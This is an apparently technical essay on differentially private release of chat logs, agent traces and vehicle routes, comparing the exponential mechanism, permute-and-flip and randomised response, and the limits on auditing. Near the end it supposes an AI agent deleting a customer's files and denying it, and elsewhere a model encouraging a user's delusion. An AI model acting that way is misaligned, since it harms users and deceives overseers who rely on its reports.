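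This construction comes from earlier work on the exponential mechanism. Jones, Leahy and Hale (2018) built the first version in *Towards Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems*. They wanted to use edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, but allowed only substitutions to keep the problem manageable. On a desktop computer, their program took 6.6 seconds to build an automaton for the 32-character string "american control conference 2019" and 1.5 seconds more to generate 40 randomised versions. Chen, Leahy and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems with Application to Markov Chains*, also allowed only substitutions, because deleting an intersection from a vehicle's route may leave the remaining ones unconnected.

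According to Chen and colleagues, generating an output takes on the order of nm steps once the distance is known, while scoring every candidate takes on the order of n·m^n. For n = 20 tokens and a vocabulary of m = 50,000, generating an output takes about a million steps and scoring every candidate takes about 10^95.

The automaton is useful when some sequences are impossible. If every sequence is allowed, the developer can get exactly the same probabilities without it, by picking d of the n positions at random and replacing the symbol in each with a different one chosen at random.

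### Keeping to sequences that could have happened

Many sequences follow rules. A car cannot move directly between two roads that do not meet, and a program cannot read from a file it has not opened. A Markov chain is a simple model of such rules. The chance of each next state depends only on the current one, and some transitions have probability zero. Replacing symbols at random would often produce an impossible sequence, and an auditor could see immediately that part of it was false.

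Chen and colleagues dealt with this by combining the automaton with the Markov chain. Each state of the combined automaton also records the last symbol written, and it has no arrows for impossible transitions, so the path counts include only feasible sequences. If no letter may follow itself in the three-letter example, only 12 of the 27 words remain, and the numbers of words at distances 0 to 3 from "abc" change from 1, 6, 12 and 8 to 1, 2, 5 and 4. These numbers no longer follow a simple formula, and they depend on the original word, but the same backward count produces them.

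The combined automaton is larger. Jones and colleagues tried an early form of it on paths through a 15-by-15 grid. It had 6,194 states and took 193 seconds to build. Generating 100 random paths then took 6.4 seconds.

Benvenuti and colleagues adapted the combined automaton to permute-and-flip and tested it on routes through 43 road segments in Gainesville, Florida. The output is always feasible but may be implausible, because the method uses the Markov chain only to tell possible transitions from impossible ones. It treats a turn that one driver in a thousand takes the same as one that nearly everyone takes. The chain has a fixed starting point, so this version leaves the first state unchanged and does not protect it if it is private.

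The developer also has to choose, without looking at the private logs, which transitions to allow. If it allowed only transitions that appear in those logs, the list of candidates could reveal that somebody had made an unusual transition.

### The hard step

With the exponential mechanism, drawing the distance is easy. Chen and colleagues gave its probability as

$$\Pr[d]=\frac{N_d\,e^{-\varepsilon d/(2b)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n}N_j\,e^{-\varepsilon j/(2b)}} .$$

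The sum has only n + 1 terms. When every sequence is allowed, it equals (1 + (m − 1)e^(−ε/2b))^n, and the distance has a binomial distribution. The exponential mechanism with this score is therefore the same as randomised response applied to each symbol independently. In the "abc" example, it keeps each letter with probability 57.6%, so it keeps all three with probability 0.576³, which is the 19.1% in the table.

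The count N_d in this formula is essential for privacy. Jones and colleagues used a slightly different score, and the corresponding formula in their paper omits the count. In sequences of 100 symbols from an alphabet of 1,000, there are about 49,000 times as many candidates at distance 2 as at distance 1. Without the count, a typical candidate at distance 1 would be at least 49,000 times as likely as one at distance 2. Changing a single symbol of the original can move a candidate from one distance to the other, so the printed formula would break the privacy guarantee for any ε below about 10.8. The 2022 version corrects the formula.

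Permute-and-flip has no formula of this kind, because a candidate's chance of winning depends on which of its rivals come earlier in the random order and fail their coin flips. McKenna and Sheldon worked out that chance by inclusion and exclusion, adding and subtracting the probabilities of overlapping events. Benvenuti and colleagues use their result to draw the distance. With p_s for the acceptance probability of candidate s, it amounts to

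$$\Pr[d]=N_d\,p_d\sum_{S}\frac{(-1)^{|S|}}{|S|+1}\prod_{s\in S}p_s ,$$

where S runs over every subset of the candidates that leaves out one chosen sequence at distance d. For "abc" there are 2^26 such subsets, or about 67 million. With four letters and words of length four, there are 256 candidates and about 6 × 10^76 subsets.

Benvenuti and colleagues point out that the counts N_d alone give the distances of all the candidates, without comparing any sequences. But the list of distances still has m^n entries, and the formula has a term for every subset of them. The paper gives no running time for this step. Benvenuti and colleagues presumably had a faster way to evaluate the formula, since they drew 2,000 routes of 14 road segments at each of many values of epsilon, but the paper does not describe one.

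McKenna and Sheldon had a faster method for short lists. It groups the subsets by size and builds up the sums one candidate at a time, so the number of steps grows with the square of the number of candidates. That is trivial for 256 candidates, but for sequences of twenty tokens it would take about 10^188 steps.

### Two cheap ways to draw the distance

Two other methods give exactly the same probabilities with much less computation. Both are derived here from results in the earlier papers, and neither appears in the 2026 paper.

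The first replaces the sum over subsets with an integral. Give every candidate a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and visit the candidates in order of arrival, which is the same as putting them in random order. Suppose candidate r arrives at time t. Another candidate s beats it only if s arrives earlier, which has probability t, and passes its coin flip, which has probability p_s. So s fails to beat r with probability 1 − p_s t. Multiplying over all the rivals and averaging over t gives r's chance of winning:

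$$\Pr[r]=p_r\int_0^1\prod_{s\neq r}(1-p_s t)\,dt .$$

Multiplying out the product and integrating each power of t gives back McKenna and Sheldon's sum, because the integral of t^k from 0 to 1 is 1/(k + 1). The integral form is much easier to evaluate because all N_j candidates at distance j contribute the same factor:

$$\Pr[d]=N_d\,p_d\int_0^1\frac{1}{1-p_d t}\prod_{j=0}^{n}(1-p_j t)^{N_j}\,dt .$$

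The product now has n + 1 factors instead of m^n. For "abc" it has four, and standard numerical integration gives the permute-and-flip column of the table. For longer sequences, a program should add logarithms instead of multiplying the factors, and it should concentrate on very small values of t. The product is almost zero once t exceeds a few times 1/A, where A is the expected number of accepted candidates.

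The second route uses the equivalence that Ding and colleagues proved: permute-and-flip is the same as adding exponential noise to every score and taking the largest total. Within one distance all the scores are equal, so only the candidate with the largest noise can win. The developer therefore needs just one number for each distance, the largest of N_d independent noise values. That maximum is below z with probability

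$$\left(1-e^{-\varepsilon z/(2b)}\right)^{N_d},$$

since all N_d values have to be below z. To draw it directly, take a random number U between 0 and 1 and compute

$$z_d=-\frac{2b}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(1-U^{1/N_d}\right).$$

The developer does this once for each distance, with a fresh U each time, and chooses the distance with the largest value of z_d − d. It then draws a sequence at that distance as before, because each of the N_d candidates is equally likely to have the largest noise.

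In the "abc" example, suppose that U is 0.5 every time, so that each maximum takes its median value. The maxima for distances 0 to 3 are then 0.69, 2.22, 2.88 and 2.49. Subtracting the distances leaves 0.69, 1.22, 0.88 and −0.51, so distance 1 wins. The original has a better score than the six words at distance 1, but the largest of their six noise draws exceeds the original's single draw by more than the difference in score.

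*A Joint Exponential Mechanism For Differentially Private Top-k* (Gillenwater, Joseph and colleagues, 2022) had already used this second route for another problem, so only its application to Hamming distances is new. The problem was to select a ranked list of the k most common items from a large set. There are far too many possible rankings to list, but few distinct scores, and the paper gives a quick way to count the rankings with each score. Its main algorithm uses the exponential mechanism and took slightly over a minute to rank 200 foods out of about 166,000. An appendix converts the algorithm to permute-and-flip by drawing, for each score, the largest exponential noise among the rankings with that score.

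In the ranking experiments, the permute-and-flip program could not handle the longest rankings because it needed the actual counts, not just their logarithms, and those counts grew too large. The same would happen with text. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can hold numbers up to about 10^308, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives more candidates than that for a text of 66 tokens.

An approximation avoids the problem. When N_d is large, 1 − U^(1/N_d) is very nearly −ln(U)/N_d, and so

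$$z_d\approx\frac{2b}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln N_d-\ln(-\ln U)\right),$$

which needs only the logarithm of the count. Above about 10^16 candidates, the difference is roughly as small as the rounding error of the computer. For twenty tokens, only distances 0, 1 and 2 have fewer candidates than that. A developer who wants to avoid even that rounding error in the counts can store them as exact whole numbers of any length, as Gillenwater and colleagues suggest for their own algorithm. The formal guarantee assumes perfect arithmetic, so a real system would need care with the random numbers as well.

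The approximation also shows when permute-and-flip stops being worthwhile. The term −ln(−ln U) is Gumbel noise, and picking the largest score after adding Gumbel noise is equivalent to the exponential mechanism. The two rules therefore treat any distance with a huge number of candidates almost identically, and can differ noticeably only if distances with few candidates have a real chance of winning. Gillenwater and colleagues saw little difference in their experiments. On three of their six datasets, all the methods they compared had essentially no error, and on the other three, the two versions of their algorithm were almost indistinguishable. But they could construct cases where the choice mattered. With 1,000 items, one with a count of 30, one with 15 and the rest with 1, permute-and-flip picked the right top two 44% of the time at ε = 1, compared with 34% for the exponential mechanism.

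### What the shortcut requires

Both routes need either the best score in advance or a way to do without it. With Hamming distance, the developer knows the best score without searching, because the original is always a candidate and scores 0. McKenna and Sheldon had asked whether knowing the best score could let permute-and-flip avoid evaluating the whole list. For short sequences it can, because the developer can generate random sequences and flip a coin for each until one passes. At ε = 1 and with a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes about 22,000 attempts on average for twenty tokens but about 3 × 10^43 for two hundred, so longer texts need the two-step method.

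The number of different scores also has to be small. A sequence of length n has only n + 1 possible Hamming distances, whatever the vocabulary size, so a text of 200 tokens needs 201 draws of noise. Finally, the developer must be able to count the candidates with each score and draw one of them uniformly. The formula for N_d or the automaton handles both.

Hamming distance meets these conditions because it counts only the positions where two sequences differ, regardless of what the symbols mean. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" adds the same distance as replacing it with an unrelated word. A score based on similarity in meaning could take a different value for almost every candidate, and counting the candidates at each value would require scoring them all.

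### Password lists from 70 million people

Researchers have already released real data by sampling from an enormous set of possible outputs. In *Differentially Private Password Frequency Lists*, Blocki, Datta and Bonneau (2016) worked with lists that show how often each distinct password occurs but not the passwords themselves. Such a list might show that the most common password has 10,000 users, the next 7,000, and so on down to passwords with a single user. Researchers use these lists to estimate how many accounts an attacker could break into with a given number of guesses.

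In May 2011, Bonneau collected password frequency counts from about 70 million Yahoo users. Yahoo refused to let him publish them without a formal model of privacy, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *My Yahoo! password histograms are now available (with differential privacy!)*. The exponential mechanism offered one, but it had to choose among all the lists of counts that could have come from that many users. Each list is a way of writing 70 million as a sum of whole numbers in descending order, and there are about 10^9,300 such lists. Blocki and colleagues found an algorithm that draws from this set efficiently.

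Yahoo then agreed to the release. The result, the *Yahoo Password Frequency Corpus* (Bonneau, 2015), is a compressed file of about 131 kilobytes that anyone can download. Blocki and colleagues report that they could closely replicate the original analysis from the randomised lists. Blocki and different co-authors later used the same algorithm to publish frequency lists based on more than 170 million LinkedIn passwords.

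This is encouraging for log sharing because the algorithm was exact and practical despite the size of the output set, and a formal guarantee led a company to release data it had previously withheld. But this was a central release, in which a little noise hides any one user and hardly affects a count in the thousands. Releasing a randomised version of a single log is much harder, because there is no data from other people to average out the changes.

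Blocki and colleagues used the exponential mechanism in their algorithm. Ding and colleagues noted in 2021 that the mechanism's simple formula was important to the algorithm's design, and they left open how to build an equally efficient version with permute-and-flip. The true list is again the best candidate and its score is known, so the second route above would work if someone could count the lists at each distance from the true one and draw from them uniformly.

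## How the error grows with vocabulary and length

The two-step method needs little computation to generate a randomised version of a single log. Whether the result still resembles the log depends on epsilon, how many symbols could appear in each position, and how many of the resulting sequences are possible. The method can work well for routes on a road map, but it destroys nearly everything in ordinary text unless epsilon is far too large to protect anyone.

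### Routes through Gainesville

The only test on real data so far is the traffic experiment in *Differential Privacy for Symbolic Trajectories via the Permute-and-Flip Mechanism*. Benvenuti and colleagues took one 14-step route through a network of 43 road segments, randomised it 2,000 times at each of many values of epsilon from 0.1 to 10, and counted the wrong steps.

At ε = 0.5, permute-and-flip and the exponential mechanism both have an average error of 12.7 steps out of 14, and the paper's sample output differs from the original at every step after the start. At ε = 5, the average error is 0.28 steps for permute-and-flip and 0.62 for the exponential mechanism, and the sample output is identical to the original. An average error of 0.28 means that at least 72% of outputs contain no error, so permute-and-flip did best at a setting where the developer would mostly be publishing the driver's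 real route.

The low error at ε = 5 also depends on the road network. If any segment could follow any other, the exponential mechanism would get about 10.9 of the 14 steps wrong at the same epsilon. On real roads, few possible routes differ from the original in only one or two places, because a driver who leaves the original route has to find a way back to it.

### The error formula

When every sequence is possible, the average error of the exponential mechanism has a simple formula. For n positions, m possible symbols and a guarantee that hides b changes, define

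$$C=(m-1)\,e^{-\varepsilon/(2b)} .$$

At each position, the original symbol has weight 1 and each of the m − 1 others has weight e^(−ε/2b), so C is the total weight of the wrong symbols. The chance of a wrong symbol is therefore C/(1 + C), and the average number of errors is

$$\frac{nC}{1+C} .$$

Chen and colleagues derived this average for the exponential mechanism, along with the variance, nC/(1 + C)². Benvenuti and colleagues proved that the same average is an upper bound for permute-and-flip. They showed that permute-and-flip's probability for each distance is the exponential mechanism's probability multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the distance grows. This makes smaller distances relatively more likely, so the average cannot rise. They also gave a lower bound and plotted both bounds for sequences of up to 20 symbols and alphabets of up to ten. The bounds were closest together for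 long sequences, large alphabets and small epsilon, and text has very long sequences and a very large alphabet.

The share of symbols that survive, 1/(1 + C), depends on vocabulary size but not on length. To keep that share constant with b = 1, epsilon has to rise by 4.6 each time the vocabulary grows tenfold.

### A page of text

Take a text of 500 tokens, roughly a page, from a vocabulary of 100,000, and let the guarantee hide a change to one token. The formula gives the following averages, which are the same for both mechanisms to far more digits than the table shows:

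| Epsilon | e^ε | Tokens that survive, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 9 |
| 20 | 490 million | 90 |
| 23.0 | 10 billion | 250 |
| 27.4 | 800 billion | 450 |

A page of tokens drawn at random would match the original in 0.005 places on average, so the output at ε = 1 is hardly better than noise. At ε = 10, 48% of outputs would keep no token in its place. Half of the tokens survive at about ε = 23 and nine in ten at about ε = 27. The results vary little between runs. At ε = 23, 95% of outputs would keep between about 228 and 272 tokens.

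Papers on this method describe much lower values as typical. Jones and colleagues put the usual range at 0.1 to ln 3 (about 1.1). At the top of that range, one token would survive in every 115 pages or so. Chen and colleagues extend the range to 10, as do Benvenuti and colleagues.

Suppose an observer knows every token of a message except one and has narrowed that one down to ten cities. With an epsilon of 23, the output shows the true city half the time. The other half, it almost always shows an unrelated token, from which the observer learns nothing. If one of the ten cities appears, the observer can be 99.99% sure that it is the right one. In practice, the developer would be publishing about half the tokens and scrambling the rest. Hiding more than one token at a time would require an even larger epsilon for the same accuracy.

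A smaller alphabet does not solve the problem. If the developer treats the text as a sequence of letters and spaces, with 27 possible symbols, half of the characters in the text stay unchanged at ε = 6.5. But the privacy guarantee then covers a change to a single character, which is rarely what anyone wants to keep private.

### When permute-and-flip does better

The two mechanisms give nearly the same result on text because so many wrong sequences could be selected instead of the original. As Ding and colleagues describe it, permute-and-flip picks uniformly at random among the candidates it accepts, which always include the original. If it also accepts K others, it picks the original with probability 1/(1 + K).

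The average value of K is the sum of the other candidates' acceptance probabilities. When every sequence is possible, that sum is

$$L=(1+C)^n-1 .$$

With a large number of candidates, each unlikely to be accepted, K has approximately a Poisson distribution with mean L. Averaging 1/(1 + K) over that distribution gives the probability that permute-and-flip releases the original. The exponential mechanism's probability is exact:

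$$\text{permute-and-flip: } \frac{1-e^{-L}}{L}\qquad\qquad \text{exponential mechanism: } \frac{1}{1+L}$$

For a large L, both are close to 1/L. For a small L, permute-and-flip alters the original with probability of about L/2 and the exponential mechanism with probability of about L. The table shows the change from one case to the other, with the epsilon that produces each L for the page of 500 tokens:

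| L | Epsilon for 500 tokens | Exponential mechanism alters the text | Permute-and-flip alters the text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.4 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 33.7 | 90.9% | 90.0% | 1.01 |
| 3 | 34.8 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 36.2 | 50.0% | 36.8% | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 40.2 | 9.1% | 4.8% | 1.88 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls by nearly the same ratio. Permute-and-flip is clearly better only from about ε = 35 upwards. At those values, the developer releases the page with one or two wrong tokens on average, or none.

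The same description of permute-and-flip also gives a strict limit on the gain, for any scores and any list of candidates. Consider a candidate r that is worse than the best one, with acceptance probability p_r, and let T be the sum of all the acceptance probabilities. If r is accepted, it shares the draw with the best candidate and with any others that pass. The average number of accepted candidates is then 1 + T or less. The average of 1/x is never less than 1 divided by the average of x, so permute-and-flip picks r with probability at least p_r/(1 + T). The exponential mechanism picks r with probability p_r/T, which is at most 1 + 1/T times as large. Since 1/T is the exponential mechanism's chance of picking the best candidate (or any one of them, if several tie),

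$$\frac{\text{error of exponential mechanism}}{\text{error of permute-and-flip}}\;\le\;1+\Pr[\text{exponential mechanism picks the best}] .$$

If the exponential mechanism releases the original 1% of the time, its error is at most 1% larger than permute-and-flip's. Its error is never more than twice permute-and-flip's, which answers the question McKenna and Sheldon left open.

The limit also casts doubt on the traffic figures. The ratio of 0.62 to 0.28 is 2.2, which exceeds the limit of 2 by too much for rounding to explain. If the exponential mechanism's true average error is 0.62, permute-and-flip's must be more than 0.31. Sampling noise or numerical error may explain the discrepancy. Permute-and-flip is still more accurate on this route, but by less than the paper's headline reduction of 55.7%.

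Raising epsilon slightly would have the same effect as switching mechanisms. When every sequence is possible, an increase of 2b ln 2, or 1.39 for b = 1, halves C. The exponential mechanism's error is then no higher than permute-and-flip's was at the original epsilon.

### Randomising each token separately

A simpler method does much better than both. Chen and colleagues also describe an online mechanism, which randomises each symbol as it arrives, without knowing what comes next. When every sequence is possible, this is ordinary randomised response. It keeps a symbol with probability

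$$\frac{1}{1+(m-1)\,e^{-\varepsilon/b}}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. The error formula is the same as before, except that C contains e^(−ε/b) instead of e^(−ε/2b). Randomised response therefore reaches any given accuracy at half the epsilon. On the page of 500 tokens, it keeps 90 tokens at ε = 10, where whole-sequence selection keeps fewer than one. Half the tokens survive at ε = 11.5 and nine in ten at ε = 13.7.

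For the word "abc" at ε = 2, with three possible letters, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Releases "abc" unchanged | Average number of wrong letters |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism | 19.1% | 1.27 |
| Permute-and-flip | 22.2% | 1.21 |
| Randomised response on each letter | 48.7% | 0.64 |

Randomised response handles one letter at a time, yet it beats the two methods that work on the whole word. Holohan, Leith and Mason proved in *Differentially Private Response Mechanisms on Categorical Data* (2015) that the exponential mechanism also amounts to randomised response here, but with more noise than it needs. The general privacy proof for the exponential mechanism allows for two effects of changing the original. A candidate's own weight can rise by a factor of e^(ε/2), and the sum of all the weights, by which the mechanism divides, can fall by the same factor. With Hamming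 distance and no forbidden sequences, the sum is (1 + C)^n for every original. Only the first effect remains, so the true privacy loss is ε/2, and the developer can double the exponent without breaking the promise of ε.

Allowing a small delta hardly helps. In Holohan and colleagues' formula, it raises the share of surviving tokens by at most delta, so a delta of one in a million preserves at most one more token per million.

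No other method can improve on randomised response across all texts. Kalantari, Sankar and Sarwate (2016), in *Robust Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Differential Privacy and Hamming Distortion*, studied the release of a single symbol by someone who knows nothing about which symbols are likely. To get the symbol wrong no more than a share D of the time, they proved, any method needs an epsilon of at least

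$$\ln\frac{(m-1)(1-D)}{D},$$

which is exactly what randomised response uses. The result extends to a text if one applies it to each position in turn, holding the other tokens fixed. Any method that hides a change to one token must, on average over all possible texts, get at least as many tokens wrong as randomised response does. With a vocabulary of 100,000, keeping nine tokens in ten on every text therefore requires an epsilon of at least 13.7, whatever the algorithm.

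Some tokens are much more common than others in real text, and a developer could take advantage of that. Kalantari and colleagues found that knowing which symbols are common helps only if the developer can tolerate an error above the probability of the rarest symbol, which is very low in a large vocabulary. Above that threshold, the best method never outputs the rarest symbols and replaces them with common ones. In the extreme case, the output is a page consisting only of the most common token. If that token makes up 5% of all text, the page gets 25 of 500 positions right on average, but it reveals nothing about the original and is useless to an auditor. Even an output with a low Hamming error is of little use if the tokens it preserves carry no information.

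### Why this does not contradict the optimality theorem

McKenna and Sheldon's optimality theorem compares permute-and-flip only with rules that stay private for any scores, even when one candidate's score rises while all the others fall. The sensitivity is the only information those rules use about how scores can change.

Hamming distances change in a much more restricted way. If the original's third token changes from "Monday" to "Friday", every candidate with "Friday" in third place moves one step closer, and every candidate with "Monday" there moves one step away. The two groups are the same size, and all other distances stay the same. The number of candidates at each distance doesn't change. Randomised response relies on this balance, so it doesn't have to allow for changes that cannot happen.

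The same shortcut, doubling the exponent of the exponential mechanism, would break the privacy guarantee on other scores. For example, if the three failures have counts of 12, 11 and 10, replacing one conversation can change the counts to 11, 10 and 11. With the exponent doubled at ε = 2, this change raises the probability of naming the third failure from 1.6% to 46.8%, a factor of 29.5. The guarantee at ε = 2 allows a factor of at most 7.4.

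The theorem also concerns an average over many score patterns. A text of a given length always has the same pattern, with one candidate at distance 0, n(m − 1) at distance 1, and so on, and a rule that is best on average may not be best for that pattern.

### When only some sequences are possible

Randomised response no longer has a guaranteed advantage when its output must follow rules, as a route must follow roads. In that case, Chen and colleagues' online mechanism chooses only among the segments that can follow the last one it released. After a wrong turn, those segments may not include the correct next one, and the mechanism cannot plan a way back because it has no access to the rest of the real route.

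They measured the effect at ε = 5 by starting the output either on the real route's first segment or on another road. When it started on the real segment, each of the first five steps was correct with a probability between 93.5% and 99.3%, which gives about 0.20 expected errors in total. When it started on another road, the first step could not be correct, and each of the next four was correct about 24% of the time. If the error rate in the first case stayed the same for all 14 steps, the total would be about 0.57 errors. That is close to the exponential mechanism's 0.62 in the later experiment on the same network, even though the online mechanism needs only half the epsilon when every sequence is possible.

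Whole-sequence selection avoids the problem because it scores complete routes. A detour with ten wrong steps counts as ten errors, so it is very unlikely to be selected. The online mechanism counts only one error when it selects the first wrong turn, and the rest follow later.

A small example shows when each method wins. Suppose that two motorways run side by side and never meet, and that each has two lanes. A log records the road and lane at each of 14 steps. Drivers can change lanes at any step, but they cannot change roads after the first. At ε = 1 and b = 1, the online mechanism picks the wrong road at the first step 35% of the time, and all 14 steps are then wrong. The average errors are:

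| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Online mechanism, step by step | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Exponential mechanism on whole routes | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| The same, with the exponent doubled | 3.8 | 0.7 |

At ε = 1, choosing a whole route is better because it almost never ends up on the wrong motorway. At ε = 3, the online mechanism rarely takes the wrong road either, and it has the lower error because it has less noise per step.

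The last row is possible because the two motorways are perfectly symmetrical. Every route has the same number of alternatives at each distance, so Holohan and colleagues' reasoning applies and the developer can double the exponent safely. In a real road network, the number of nearby alternatives and the sum of the weights both vary from route to route. The developer would have to work out how much that sum can change between neighbouring routes before removing any of the extra noise.

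## What the guarantee hides: a token, a conversation or a person

The epsilons given so far for text cover a change to a single token, but a chatbot user usually wants to keep readers from learning a fact about her, such as that she has diabetes, which she may have mentioned ten times.

If a developer randomises each token of a 500-token page separately at ε = 10, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single mention of "diabetes" survives 18% of the time. If the page has ten mentions, at least one survives 86% of the time. A page that never mentions diabetes would show the word by chance only 0.4% of the time, so seeing it even once is strong evidence that the original page mentioned it. With ten mentions, the developer has very probably published the diagnosis, even though the guarantee holds for every token.

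### From one token to one person

If two datasets differ in k units, changing one unit at a time turns the first into the second in k steps. Each step can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so k steps can multiply it by at most e^(kε). A guarantee of ε for one unit is therefore a guarantee of kε for k units, a rule known as group privacy.

The table applies it to randomised response at ε = 11.5 per token, the setting that keeps half of the tokens on the page:

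| What the release should hide | Tokens that may change | Total epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 11.5 |
| A diagnosis mentioned ten times | 10 | 115 |
| A page-long conversation | 500 | 5,750 |
| Forty such conversations from one person | 20,000 | 230,000 |

A better analysis would not lower these totals, because randomised response reaches them exactly in the cases where every changed token is kept in the output. Limiting the person with forty conversations to a total epsilon of 1 leaves 0.00005 for each token, which makes the output practically a random string.

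The permute-and-flip method's parameter b, the number of changed positions that the guarantee covers, involves the same trade-off. With b = 10, the method needs ε = 230 to keep half of the page, ten times as much as with b = 1. If b equals the length of the log, every other log of that length is a neighbour, so the guarantee covers the whole content. At ε = 1, the error formula then gives 0.005 surviving tokens per page, the same as for a page of tokens drawn at random.

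Delta grows much faster than epsilon. For k units it becomes

$$\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+e^{2\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right).$$

Suppose a developer protects each conversation with ε = 1 and a δ of one in a billion. For a person with twenty conversations, epsilon rises to 20 and delta to 0.28, which is effectively no protection. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) gives another example, from a survey of systems that answer questions from private document collections. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001, both typical of those systems, two documents from the same person bring delta to 2.2. Any delta of 1 or more guarantees nothing, because delta bounds a probability.

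Zhang also found that a reported epsilon of 10 covered a single answer in some systems, but a whole series of answers or an entire released collection in others. All five systems in the comparison protect documents, which is equivalent to protecting people only if each person contributes one document. The benchmarks do not report how many documents each person has. A developer with user accounts can enforce a limit of one per person by drawing one conversation at random from each account. The auditor then cannot see patterns that appear only across conversations, such as a model gradually encouraging a user's delusion over several weeks.

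### What the Hamming distance leaves exposed

The guarantee in *Differential Privacy for Symbolic Trajectories via the Permute-and-Flip Mechanism* compares only sequences of equal length, and the output always has the same length as the original. An auditor therefore learns exactly how many tokens a message had or how many steps an agent took. Someone who already knows roughly when a person used the system, and for how long, may be able to identify that person's log from its length.

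The equal-length rule also excludes many ordinary changes. If a two-token diagnosis replaces a one-token diagnosis, the log becomes one token longer, and the guarantee does not apply to the two versions. Padding all logs to a common length hides the length, but the extra token still shifts everything after it by one place, so changing one word can count as hundreds of changes in Hamming distance.

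The Markov version leaves the first state unchanged, so every randomised route in the Gainesville test starts on SW 34th Street, as the real one does. A driver's starting point is often their home. The developer could avoid revealing it by adding an artificial first state that any real state can follow, so that the method also randomises the real starting point.

### Secrets in other people's logs

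Even a guarantee that covers everything a person has written may not cover everything about that person. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) explain the protection of the 2020 US census by imagining that the Census Bureau replaces one respondent's record with a fixed one before it computes anything. Anything an observer infers about her from that hypothetical release cannot be due to her own answers. They assume that each person's data sit in one record, which is reasonable for a census.

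Chat logs break the assumption that information about a person appears only in that person's own logs. When a woman asks a chatbot how to support her brother through chemotherapy, her log records his illness, even though he may never have used the product. Replacing his own logs would not hide it. A guarantee that covers everything one person wrote still protects him, because it covers all of his sister's logs. But if his wife and his manager also ask about his illness, hiding it means changing three people's logs, which triples epsilon. If a hundred pupils discuss a teacher, epsilon grows a hundredfold and the bound becomes useless.

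The developer could instead define the unit as everything *about* one person. It would then have to find every passage that refers to that person, including those that never name them, and masking software fails at this task.

### Protecting a chosen fact

Some developers may want to hide only particular facts. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents such a guarantee for assistants with long-term memory. In its example, a meal-planning app asks a user's assistant for advice. The app cannot read the assistant's memory, but if the suggestions repeatedly account for blood sugar, the app can infer that the user has diabetes.

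The privacy unit is an attribute such as diabetes. Two memories are neighbours if they differ only in the entries that could imply the attribute, alone or together. A trusted program reads the memory and uses the exponential mechanism to pick an instruction from a fixed public list, such as giving advice suitable for someone watching their blood sugar. The model that writes the reply receives only this instruction, the question and the earlier exchange. Each pick uses part of the privacy budget of every attribute whose entries the program read. Once a budget is too small for another pick, the program gives a generic instruction.

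Kim and colleagues allowed a total ε of 2 per attribute over 16 questions and trained classifiers to use the replies to tell neighbouring memories apart. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the classifiers ranked a pair of transcripts correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 84% when the model received the raw memory entries. The private replies used relevant personal information nearly as much as replies based on the raw entries (0.51 against 0.52), while replies with no access to memory scored 0.43.

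The guarantee depends on a complete list of the entries that could imply each attribute. If the list for diabetes omits an entry, the guarantee doesn't cover changes to that entry. Privacy losses also add up across attributes, so hiding both diabetes and debt at ε = 2 each gives a total of 4. In one test, Kim and colleagues deliberately counted the loss for only one of the attributes that a read affected, and the program recorded a loss of 2 instead of the true 4.

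This design works well because the private step is a choice from a short list, which a chat log doesn't have. Almost anything in a log might imply that the user has diabetes, including a question about test strips, an appointment at a foot clinic or the times of the user's meals. The tokens to protect can therefore make up a large part of the log, and group privacy applies to all of them.

### Why the release cannot contain a real log

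An auditor might accept fewer logs in return for genuine ones. Differential privacy rules this out for any log that the guarantee covers. Zhang's argument concerns systems that show their source documents, but it applies equally to logs. Let S be the event that the release contains a particular log word for word, and suppose that nobody else's data could produce that text. Without the log in the dataset, S has probability zero. The definition then requires

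$$\Pr[S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\delta=\delta ,$$

however large epsilon is.

Random sampling does not help, because handing over even one log in a thousand would require a δ of at least 0.001. Masking names does not help either if the remaining text could have come from only one log. Randomised text avoids the problem because any log could have produced any output, although usually with a tiny probability.

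### Detecting an incident in one person's logs

Suppose that an agent deleted a customer's files and then denied it, and that the only trace is in that customer's logs. The auditor receives a release that protects everything from one person, and raises an alarm if the release looks suspicious by some rule. Let α be the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm if the customer's logs had been harmless. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the set of outputs that trigger the alarm gives

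$$\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\text{incident}]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\delta .$$

*A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008) contains this result for δ = 0. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a negligible delta, the auditor detects the incident at most 2.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 20% of the time at ε = 3, whatever rule or amount of computing power the auditor uses. The same inequality that stops a snoop from learning about the customer's illness also limits a well-intentioned auditor.

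At ε = 5, the formula gives more than 100%, so a different limit applies. The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, and from this Zhang derives a maximum detection rate of 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α), which is 99.3% here. A single incident therefore becomes reliably detectable only at values of ε that also let an observer become nearly certain of a yes-or-no fact about the customer.

The limit is just as severe when the auditor tests many people separately. Suppose 200 of 20 million people have such an incident in their logs, and the developer randomises each person's logs at ε = 1. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor would find at most about five of the 200, along with about 200,000 false alarms.

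If the incident affects k people, group privacy replaces ε with kε, so the limit loosens quickly as k grows. The table gives the limit at ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also shows how well an auditor would do with a centrally released count of the people affected, with Laplace noise added. The auditor raises an alarm when the published count exceeds 3.9, which happens 1% of the time if the true count is zero.

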